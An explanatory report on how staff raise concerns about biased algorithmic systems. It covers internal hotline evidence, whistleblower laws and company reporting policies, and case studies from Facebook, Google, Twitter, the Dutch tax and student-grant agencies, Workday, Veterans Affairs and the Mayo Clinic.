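The developer's engineers know an AI system's data and design, while the deployer's staff see how it affects people, and often no single person knows both. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 217 software practitioners. Only about a third of those who answered the relevant question said it was always clear how their code would affect users.

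Staff are also poor at noticing moderate gaps. A recruiter who handles 20 applicants from each of two groups, with pass rates of 50% and 40%, would see about ten people pass from one group and eight from the other, which few people would find suspicious. Reporting channels are therefore more likely to reveal a questionable decision that someone witnessed than a difference that only appears in thousands of records.

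### Two million hotline reports

The largest body of evidence on reporting channels concerns ordinary corporate misconduct. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies, using records from a firm that supplies reporting systems. Companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and major lawsuits.

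The researchers summarise an earlier version of the study, which covered over 900 companies, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*. They measured hotline use in three ways, including the number of reports. In the following year, companies whose use was one standard deviation higher had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%.

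If use follows a bell curve, a company one standard deviation above the average uses its reporting system more than about 84% of companies do. If an average company had 100 lawsuits and paid $10 million over three years, this company would have about 93 lawsuits and pay about $8 million.

These are correlations, and good management could explain them. If well-run companies got 20 reports per 1,000 employees and faced five lawsuits each, while badly run companies got five reports and faced eight lawsuits, more reports would go with fewer lawsuits even if nobody read the reports. The study gives some reason to suspect this. Companies that used their systems heavily were older and more profitable. Companies with weaker governance used their systems less, as did companies whose accounts showed signs that managers were adjusting the reported earnings.

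Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports faced fewer lawsuits. This is good evidence against the idea that more reports simply mean more wrongdoing, since more wrongdoing should have led to more lawsuits. The researchers infer that reports help managers deal with problems early. They also found no sign that companies with many internal reports had more reports to regulators. But to show that the reports themselves prevented lawsuits, a study would need something like a company that introduced its hotline in randomly chosen offices first.

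The findings apply even less directly to biased AI, because the reports were about matters such as harassment, accounting, workplace safety and theft. Employees know when a manager harasses them and can sue, but job applicants usually don't know that a biased model rejected them, so the number of lawsuits would be a poor measure of the harm. Investigators can often settle a complaint of theft by interviewing people and checking records, whereas a complaint about a model may require a new statistical test.

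One lesson that probably carries over is that a developer that receives 30 internal reports about bias in a year does not necessarily have worse models than one that receives none. The first developer's staff may just be more willing to report.

### What staff do with their concerns

In the survey by Olson and colleagues, 123 of the 217 practitioners (57%) said that their employer's software had ethical issues. Of the people with such concerns, only 19% rarely or never shared their views with more senior colleagues. But a quarter said they could rarely or never intervene, and just 61% felt that their opinions were valued. Of the 116 who answered a question about the final product, 31 said that speaking up rarely or never influenced it.

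So most of these people did speak up, at least informally. The survey did not ask whether they used a hotline.

It also covered all kinds of software and all kinds of ethical concern. The most common topics in the written examples were privacy, accessibility, accountability, transparency and the environment. Accessibility comes closest to bias, since software that fails with a screen reader works worse for blind people. In response to a separate, more relevant question, 37% of practitioners said that when their teams developed new features, they rarely or never considered how these might affect demographic groups differently.

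Commercial pressure seems to be one obstacle. Of the 22 people who said meeting deadlines was the top priority, 14 said it interfered with ethical considerations. So did 14 of the 25 who put investors' expectations first.

In the survey, women and Black practitioners were more likely than men and white practitioners to feel that their employers valued their opinions, but this does not show that companies listen to them more. The two largest groups in the sample were white men from richer countries and Black women from poorer ones, so it is hard to separate the effects of race and gender from those of country and workplace. The respondents were also volunteers on a website that pays people to take surveys.

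Olson and colleagues cite earlier research that found similar obstacles. Widder and colleagues (2023) found that dealing with an ethical concern often depended on one person's determination to overcome organisational barriers. In a study by Madaio and colleagues, efforts to make AI fairer relied on individual advocates and improvised processes, and were undermined by the organisation's culture. If this work depends on individuals, it can stop when one committed person leaves.

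For the doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine AI practitioners specifically about bias. Many said that ethical standards were weakly enforced and that employers supported responsible work inconsistently. They had to justify spending time on fairness in workplaces driven by deadlines and budgets, and several wanted regulators to set common standards. The study can explain how these pressures work, but nine interviews are too few to estimate how common they are.

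AIWI has interviewed current and former staff of the leading AI developers. Its campaign page, *AI Companies*, says a large share did not know about or understand their employer's reporting system. One person expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former employee said managers would automatically learn if someone took training on how to report. AIWI does not give the number of interviews, and it campaigns on the issue, so these accounts are best read as examples. It is also running an anonymous survey with Coventry University at six companies, which may eventually provide firmer evidence.

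Fear of retaliation has some basis. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examined whistleblowers from a range of industries. Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67% of them, or about 17 to 20 people, and 43% to 57% had their careers harmed. Only 13% reported anonymously. Many also doubted that anyone would act on what they said. These figures may overstate the usual risk, because an employee whose manager thanks them and fixes the dataset is unlikely to become a case study.

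The same problem affects figures that AIWI quotes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a financial regulator that pays rewards to whistleblowers. About 75% of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, but internal reporters accounted for 95% of documented retaliation cases. These figures describe different groups of people, and neither shows what share of all internal reporters suffer retaliation. The gap still suggests that internal reporting is riskier, since both figures should be about 75% if it carried no extra risk. This is plausible because an employer cannot easily punish someone for a confidential report it doesn't know about.

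### Which reports the law protects

A company's promise not to retaliate may not be enforceable in court, so employees depend largely on the law. The main laws and proposals differ in whether they would protect someone who reports bias:

| Law or bill | Whom it protects | What the report must be about | Does bias qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Public and private employees in California | A breach of any law or regulation | Yes, if the bias appears to be illegal |
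| California's SB 53 | Staff of large AI developers who work on the most serious safety risks | A danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Almost never |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors and others | A breach of certain EU laws, with the AI Act due to join them on 2 August 2026 | Yes, if it involves a breach of one of those laws |
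| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law involving AI, a serious danger to the public, or a security failure | Probably, if the bias breaks federal law |

For most staff at AI developers in California, the ordinary labour code is the most useful protection against retaliation for reporting bias. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the code protects staff who report to the government or within the company. An engineer who reports that a hiring tool illegally discriminates should be protected, but one who reports that an image generator shows nearly all chief executives as men might not be, because that may not break any law.

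Uncertainty about discrimination law therefore affects whistleblowers too. The Justice Department now disputes that unequal results alone can make an employer liable under federal law. An employee who has found a low impact ratio but no evidence of intent may find it hard to tell whether reporting it would count as reporting illegal conduct. State discrimination law may still provide a basis for treating the conduct as illegal.

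SB 53, which California adopted in September 2025, requires large developers to offer an anonymous channel and monthly updates on an investigation, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026). But it is much narrower than the labour code. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that it covers a safety risk only if the risk threatens more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A tool that unfairly rejects thousands of applicants would be very unlikely to meet that threshold. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments also reduced the number of people who qualify for protection.

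In the European Union, the relevant question is whether the developer or deployer has broken a particular duty. Before August 2026, the whistleblower directive could cover some reports about AI, such as those on personal data or consumer protection, but Cleary Gottlieb's list of those areas does not include discrimination. Adding the AI Act should help, because someone who reveals that the developer of a high-risk tool skipped the act's required check for biased data would be reporting a breach.

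However, that protection depends on when the duty takes effect, and the Commission has proposed postponing the duty. If a developer does not yet have to check its data, an employee who reports that it hasn't may not be reporting a breach of the AI Act. Meanwhile, the EU has set up an online tool that lets people anonymously report suspected breaches to its AI Office.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the US bill in May 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but neither proposal had become law by August. Sayidali and colleagues favour Grassley's bill because it would protect warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken the law. A warning about a biased medical tool might qualify, but one about a biased hiring tool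 probably would not. A report that the hiring tool breaks federal discrimination law could still qualify under the bill's other main provision, though a report of a breach of state law alone would not.

Confidentiality agreements can discourage even people whom the law protects. In November 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported frustration over such terms at Google DeepMind in London. US federal law gives people immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. This immunity does not cover telling a journalist or reporting a bias that is harmful but legal.

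### The campaign to publish reporting policies

Employees need to know what their employer has promised before they can compare it with the law. In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign, with more than 35 signatories, for AI companies to publish their reporting policies. AIWI also wants companies to publish results, such as how many reports they receive and resolve, how many complaints of retaliation they get, and how many people leave after reporting.

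OpenAI published a whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a controversy over agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found that Anthropic had no public policy in November 2025 but planned to share more. Anthropic published part of its policy the next month, and OpenAI expanded its own from 3 pages to 13 in January 2026. According to AIWI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published theirs by then.

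The Information reports that an unnamed company sent AIWI a legal letter demanding that it stop. It also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. That argument has some force against a law that lets staff reveal a model's design to anyone, but little against publishing a policy, which only needs to explain who receives a report and what happens next.

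Whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy is not a reliable sign of the policy's quality. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), Google averaged 4.9, slightly ahead of OpenAI at 4.8 and Anthropic at 4.7, although only OpenAI's policy was public among the three. Meta scored 2.2 and xAI 1.0. Each item could score up to 10, so even the leaders did badly overall. The scores predate the newer policies from Anthropic and OpenAI.

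A good policy can also fail in practice. Koch, who co-leads AIWI, and two co-authors criticised OpenAI for dismissing three safety researchers in autumn 2026. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) acknowledges that OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, and that they dispute this. Although the dispute was not about bias, other employees may consider it when deciding whether to speak up.

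Data on the outcomes of reports would be more informative than companies' reporting policies. AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54% of 70 Dutch companies published statistics on whistleblowing cases, but AIWI found no major AI company that regularly published figures on outcomes. For bias, the useful figures would be how many reports concerned it, how many led to a change in a model or dataset, and whether a later test confirmed an improvement. Anthropic has promised to monitor and review its reporting system, without explaining what it will measure.

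## Case reports of concerns raised about biased systems

Few companies publish what happens to internal reports, so outsiders learn about them mainly from leaks, lawsuits and official inquiries. Unlike most hotline statistics, these sources can show how a particular concern arose and how the organisation responded. But the parties often disagree about what happened, and several of the best-known accounts rely on anonymous employees or on claims that no court has tested.

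### Facebook's research on race

In mid-2019 a team at Facebook tested proposed rules for automatically disabling Instagram accounts for offences such as bullying and hate speech. The team found that Black users were about 50% more likely than white users to lose their accounts, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Researchers Say Higher-Ups Ignored Their Findings on Instagram’s Racist Algorithm*. The article summarises an NBC News investigation based on interviews with eight current and former employees.

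The employees said that when the team reported this, managers told them to stop studying racial bias in the company's moderation tools. The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors* adds that managers told them not to share the findings with colleagues. Instagram later launched revised rules. These may have solved the problem, but the employees, who were best placed to check, said they were not allowed to test them for racial bias.

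Facebook said the team's method was flawed, and did not deny stopping the research. Alex Schultz, a vice-president, told The Hill that the company had not ignored the findings but had set extra standards to make sure that staff studied bias rigorously and ethically.

The company had some reason to be concerned about the method, because the researchers had inferred each user's race from activity on the app. Random mistakes in these guesses would usually make a real gap look smaller. But if people who often post about racism were more likely both to be classed as Black and to trigger the moderation software, the method could exaggerate the gap. This concern justified designing a better test, but not leaving the revised rules untested.

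Facebook eventually worked on better measurements. Roy Austin, then the company's vice-president for civil rights, described a plan in *Race Data Measurement and Meta’s Commitment to Fair and Inclusive Products* (2021) to estimate users' race from surnames and postcodes and to supplement this with voluntary surveys. He told NPR that without such data Meta could not say whether its platforms treated Black users differently (MPR News, *Facebook will examine whether it treats Black users differently*, 2021).

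Another internal project looked at which hate speech Facebook's software removed. The Washington Post obtained documents from the project, and the Press Herald republished the Post's story. In 2019 the researchers asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 examples of hate speech. Of the ten that users rated worst, five attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. The software was much better at finding common, milder insults such as "men are pigs". According to one document from April 2020, about 90% of the hate speech subject to removal was contemptuous statements about white people and men, although the period this figure covers is unclear.

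Facebook said in 2019 that its software caught more than 80% of hate speech before users reported it, but this figure did not show whether the software missed the worst posts. A program that caught all of 800 mild insults and none of 200 vicious ones would also catch 80%.

The researchers proposed that the software automatically remove hate speech only when it targeted one of five groups, including Black people, Jews and Muslims. It would still remove threats of violence against anyone, and users could still report other posts. In February 2020 Joel Kaplan, the head of global public policy, and other leaders rejected most of the plan. People familiar with the discussion said the leaders feared that the plan protected some groups over others, and a document prepared for Kaplan warned of objections from "conservative partners".

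A Facebook spokesman said the full plan would have meant fewer automatic removals of, for instance, claims that women are inferior. This was a real drawback because women were not among the five groups, though the researchers hoped to add more groups later. The leaders did agree to stop automatically removing insults aimed at white people, men and Americans. That change alone would make removals look more balanced without removing any more attacks on Black users.

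The company also planned to get better at catching the worst posts. In December, Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020) reported in *Facebook is overhauling its hate speech algorithms* that this work was at an early stage. People involved in the project later told the Post that the company's half-measures had left minorities more exposed to abuse. Facebook said it had reduced hate speech to 0.03% of content, but an overall rate cannot show whether Black users saw less of it.

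The research did not reach the team that carried out the civil rights audit Facebook had commissioned. Laura Murphy, who led the audit, said the company had told her that it did not record which groups hate speech targeted. Facebook said it had approached the audit with "transparency and openness". Murphy did not allege bad intent, but a commissioned auditor can easily miss a bias if the company does not mention that its staff have already measured it.

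The audit still led to some changes, including the creation of Austin's civil rights team. Austin (2023), in *An Update on Meta's Civil Rights Progress*, reported that 97 of the audit's 117 recommendations and action items were complete or "ongoing work", and that Meta had declined six. This is the company's own count, and it does not separate finished items from ongoing ones or show whether users were better off. Austin left in January 2025, the same week Meta ended its diversity programmes, according to Axios (2025).

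### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

Google's best-known dispute over AI bias concerned a research paper. Timnit Gebru, one of the two researchers behind *Gender Shades*, was co-leading Google's Ethical AI team in 2020 when she and several co-authors wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They warned that language models trained on huge amounts of web text absorb racist and sexist views, and that such datasets are too large to document properly. They also criticised the models' environmental impact. Google was already using a language model in its search engine.

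Gebru submitted the paper to Google's internal review. Managers later told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. In December 2020, Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. Gebru says she did not resign and that Google fired her.

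Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, told staff that the paper had reached reviewers only a day before its deadline, when they needed two weeks. He also said it ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues replied that Google often approved papers at short notice. Outside reviewers later accepted the paper for an academic conference. That does not prove Dean's criticisms wrong, but they sound like reasons to ask for revisions, not to demand a withdrawal.

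That same month, Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics and asked some authors to take a more positive tone. This makes it more plausible that the company's interests influenced the decision in Gebru's case, but does not prove it.

Thousands of Google employees and outside researchers signed a letter of protest. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that the episode had led some staff to question their place at the company. In February 2021 Google announced new procedures for handling sensitive departures. It also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, whom it accused of moving confidential files out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching old messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

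It is unclear whether people affected by biased language models benefited. The dispute brought the paper far more readers than it would otherwise have had, but no before-and-after test of a Google model exists to show an effect. The clearest consequences were for the staff, whose team lost both of its leaders within three months.

### Twitter's image-cropping tool

In September 2020, Twitter users complained about the model the company had used since 2018 to crop large photos for previews. The developers had trained it on records of where people look in a picture, so that the preview would show the part most likely to attract attention. Users posted long images with a white person's face at one end and a Black person's at the other, and found that the preview often showed only the white person.

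Twitter replied that it had tested the model for racial and gender bias before launch and found none, but that the examples showed it had more work to do. Its researchers then ran a larger test on pairs of celebrities' photos. With equal treatment, each person in a pair would have a 50% chance of appearing in the preview. In 2021 the company published these departures from equal treatment:

| Groups compared | Difference from equal treatment |
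|---|---|
| Women and men | 8% in favour of women |
| White and Black people | 4% in favour of white people |
| White and Black women | 7% in favour of white women |
| White and Black men | 2% in favour of white men |

If the figures are percentage points, the model chose the white person in about 54 of every 100 pairs. That is a much smaller preference than the viral posts suggested, probably because people shared the most striking examples. A tester would need about 1,200 random pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a preference that small. The users were right that there was a bias, but their examples could not show how large it was.

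Twitter's researchers argued that adjusting the model until the percentages were equal would not be enough, because people should decide for themselves how they appear in a photo and the model would still prevent that. Twitter began showing ordinary photos in full on phones in May 2021 and on its website later that year, so users could see how a photo would look before posting it. This is one of the few cases in which people complained, the company confirmed the bias and the people affected got a remedy, although the harm was minor compared with losing a job or a benefit.

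That summer Twitter also held what it called the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty. A bias bounty pays outsiders for finding bias in a system, much as software companies pay for reports of security flaws. Twitter released the cropping model's code, gave people about a week to study it and offered prizes of up to $3,500.

The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, generated artificial faces and altered them to see which changes raised the model's score. The model tended to give higher scores to faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Other entrants found that the model was more likely to crop out people with white hair, and that it favoured Latin script over Arabic in pictures containing both. Twitter's published test had covered only race and gender, so the outsiders found problems the company had not looked for.

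A bounty reverses the financial incentive of a commissioned audit, because entrants earn money by finding problems. However, a lack of reports gives little reassurance, because entrants choose what to test. If nobody tests disabled people's photos, for example, the company learns nothing about how its system handles them. The company also chooses which system to open up. Twitter picked one that it had already stopped using for most photos on phones, so bad results did it little harm. Kulynych made the related criticism that treating harms as bugs overlooks technology that is harmful by design.

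In November 2022, days after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company laid off nearly all of the team that had run the bounty, including its director, Rumman Chowdhury. Twitter still showed photos uncropped, but it had lost the people who might have found other problems.

### A memo and an audit in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. For several years it used a model to flag applications that were likely to contain mistakes or fraud, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials then checked the flagged applications, and even a small mistake could lead them to reclaim the whole allowance, which for some families came to tens of thousands of euros.

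In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, examined how it had treated parents who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven. She told managers in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. The memo was a legal opinion and did not audit the model or compare groups statistically.

Managers did not follow the advice, and the public learned of the memo only in 2020. The authority had long maintained that the law required it to reclaim the full amount, and the highest administrative court accepted that interpretation until October 2019. This interpretation only partly explains what happened. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman examined 232 of these families' cases and criticised the authority for stopping their payments without first establishing that they had done anything wrong.

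The Eindhoven parents began to receive compensation in December 2019, more than two and a half years after the memo. By then the authority had wronged thousands of other families in similar ways. In 2020 the Dutch data protection regulator found that the authority's use of nationality had been discriminatory. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Wronged parents, many of whom had been in debt for years, became entitled to at least €30,000 each.

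The Dutch student-grant agency, DUO, responded much faster to a later finding of bias. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and DUO used a risk profile to decide whose homes its inspectors should visit. The profile gave higher scores to students who were younger, took vocational courses or lived close to their parents, and it did not use ethnicity.

These criteria could still disadvantage an ethnic group. Suppose that 60% of students with a migration background take vocational courses, compared with 30% of other students, and that inspectors visit one in ten vocational students and nobody else. Students with a migration background would be twice as likely to get a visit (6% against 3%), even if they cheated no more often than other students.

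In 2023 lawyers told Dutch journalists that nearly all their clients accused of this kind of fraud had a migration background. The education minister suspended the profile, and the government commissioned an audit from the consultancy PwC. The audit found that the checks had indirectly discriminated against these students, and the minister apologised in March 2024. That November the government set aside €61 million for more than 10,000 students, an average of about €6,000 each. It reasoned that it could not rely on the inspectors' findings because DUO had unlawfully selected whom to visit, so students could get their money back whether or not they had broken the rules.

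The audit led to compensation in about eight months. It had advantages over Palmen's memo because it was public, measured a difference between groups, and came after journalists had raised the issue. But between the memo and the audit, the childcare scandal had brought down a government, which gave ministers a strong reason to act quickly on a similar finding. DUO had also used the profile for more than a decade before any outsider successfully challenged it.

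### Rejected applicants against Workday

Job applicants usually cannot inspect the tool that rejected them or see how other applicants fared. They can get some of this information through a lawsuit, because US courts can order a company to hand over evidence before trial, a process called discovery.

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated on all three grounds (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). Mobley says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). According to the complaint, one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The timing suggests that no person read the application, but it does not show whether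 the software rejected him for his age or race or for a missing qualification.

The case has continued despite several attempts to end it. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other older applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that a judge refused to dismiss claims against Workday in June 2026. Workday also argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply, which a judge called "odd", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. The plaintiffs now want to represent everyone the tools may have affected, which could be millions of people.

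On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to reject that request and to break up the group of older applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company says that its customers make the hiring decisions, and that each chooses whether to switch on the disputed features and how to set them up. It also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the 15,000.

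The last point shows how hard it is for applicants to build such a case. To stay in the group, they must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by the AI features, but they normally have no way of knowing whether they were. Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data obtained in discovery does not include it. If so, the large set of records obtained through the court's powers is not enough on its own to answer the main question in the age claim.

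Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison would be useful if it used rates. Suppose a group of applicants hears nothing from 95% of the employers that use a feature and 90% of those that don't. Almost every applicant would describe the same experience with both, although the chance of a reply is half as high where the feature is on. The comparison would also have to allow for differences between the jobs.

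These are one side's arguments, and the court has not ruled on them. It will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether Workday's tools are biased, and the applicants have not yet gained anything from the case except some of the company's records.

### Retaliation claims at Veterans Affairs and the Mayo Clinic

In two cases from 2026, people say they lost their jobs after criticising AI projects. Neither case appears to involve bias between groups, but both include unusually detailed accounts of what happened after someone raised a concern.

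The US Department of Veterans Affairs introduced an AI tool that was supposed to save three to five days on each disability claim. In March 2021, a worker who tested it told a supervisor that its predictions were wrong. According to *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026), the worker's analysis of 716,000 claims found that the tool slowed them by five days on average. The department repackaged the tool without changing the underlying model. The worker then went to the chief technology officer, and in July the department withdrew the tool because it probably did not reduce waiting times.

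The day before the withdrawal, the same officer had recommended ending the worker's contract, and the department removed him that month. In September 2026 an appeals court revived his whistleblower case, which an employment board had dismissed. The court found his allegations serious and detailed enough for the board to hear, but it did not decide whether the department had retaliated. The veterans seem to have benefited from his report.

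The Mayo Clinic case is at an earlier stage. *AI expert alleges Mayo Clinic fired her over compliance complaints* (Romero, 2026) describes a lawsuit that a former research director filed in July. She says she repeatedly raised concerns about patient privacy and about colleagues who skipped or rushed the ethical review of AI research. Her complaint alleges that one team deleted results to hide a 67% error rate, and that whistleblowers had filed ten separate reports with similar concerns about that project.

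She alleges that managers put her on a disciplinary plan after she went to the legal department, then eliminated her job while she was on medical leave. According to the complaint, managers told her she was a poor "cultural fit", and the personnel department found that the plan did not break clinic policy. None of the allegations has been proven. It is also unclear whether any patients were harmed or whether the clinic changed the project.

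### Which cases become public

Successful internal reports are probably much more common than these cases suggest. When a team fixes a problem before launch, no leak or lawsuit makes it public, and the team may not even record it as a report.

If ignored concerns about bias become public more often than resolved ones, the known cases can greatly exaggerate the failure rate. Suppose staff raise 1,000 concerns, and their employers resolve 900 and ignore 100. If 1% of the resolved concerns and 20% of the ignored ones become public, people will hear about 9 successes and 20 failures. About 69% of the known cases will be failures, compared with 10% of all cases.

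Those numbers are invented, and the distortion could also go the other way. Many people whose managers ignore them give up or change jobs, and their concerns stay hidden too. Palmen's memo was unknown outside the government for three years, and the Facebook findings came out only because employees spoke to reporters. But a company that handles a complaint well may publicise it, as Twitter did.

The known cases also involve unusually prominent organisations. A journalist is more likely to investigate Google than a small firm that sells tenant-screening software, and a lawyer is more likely to sue a vendor with thousands of customers. To find out how often raising a concern leads to a fix, researchers would need a complete list of the concerns staff had raised at a range of organisations, including concerns that never became public.
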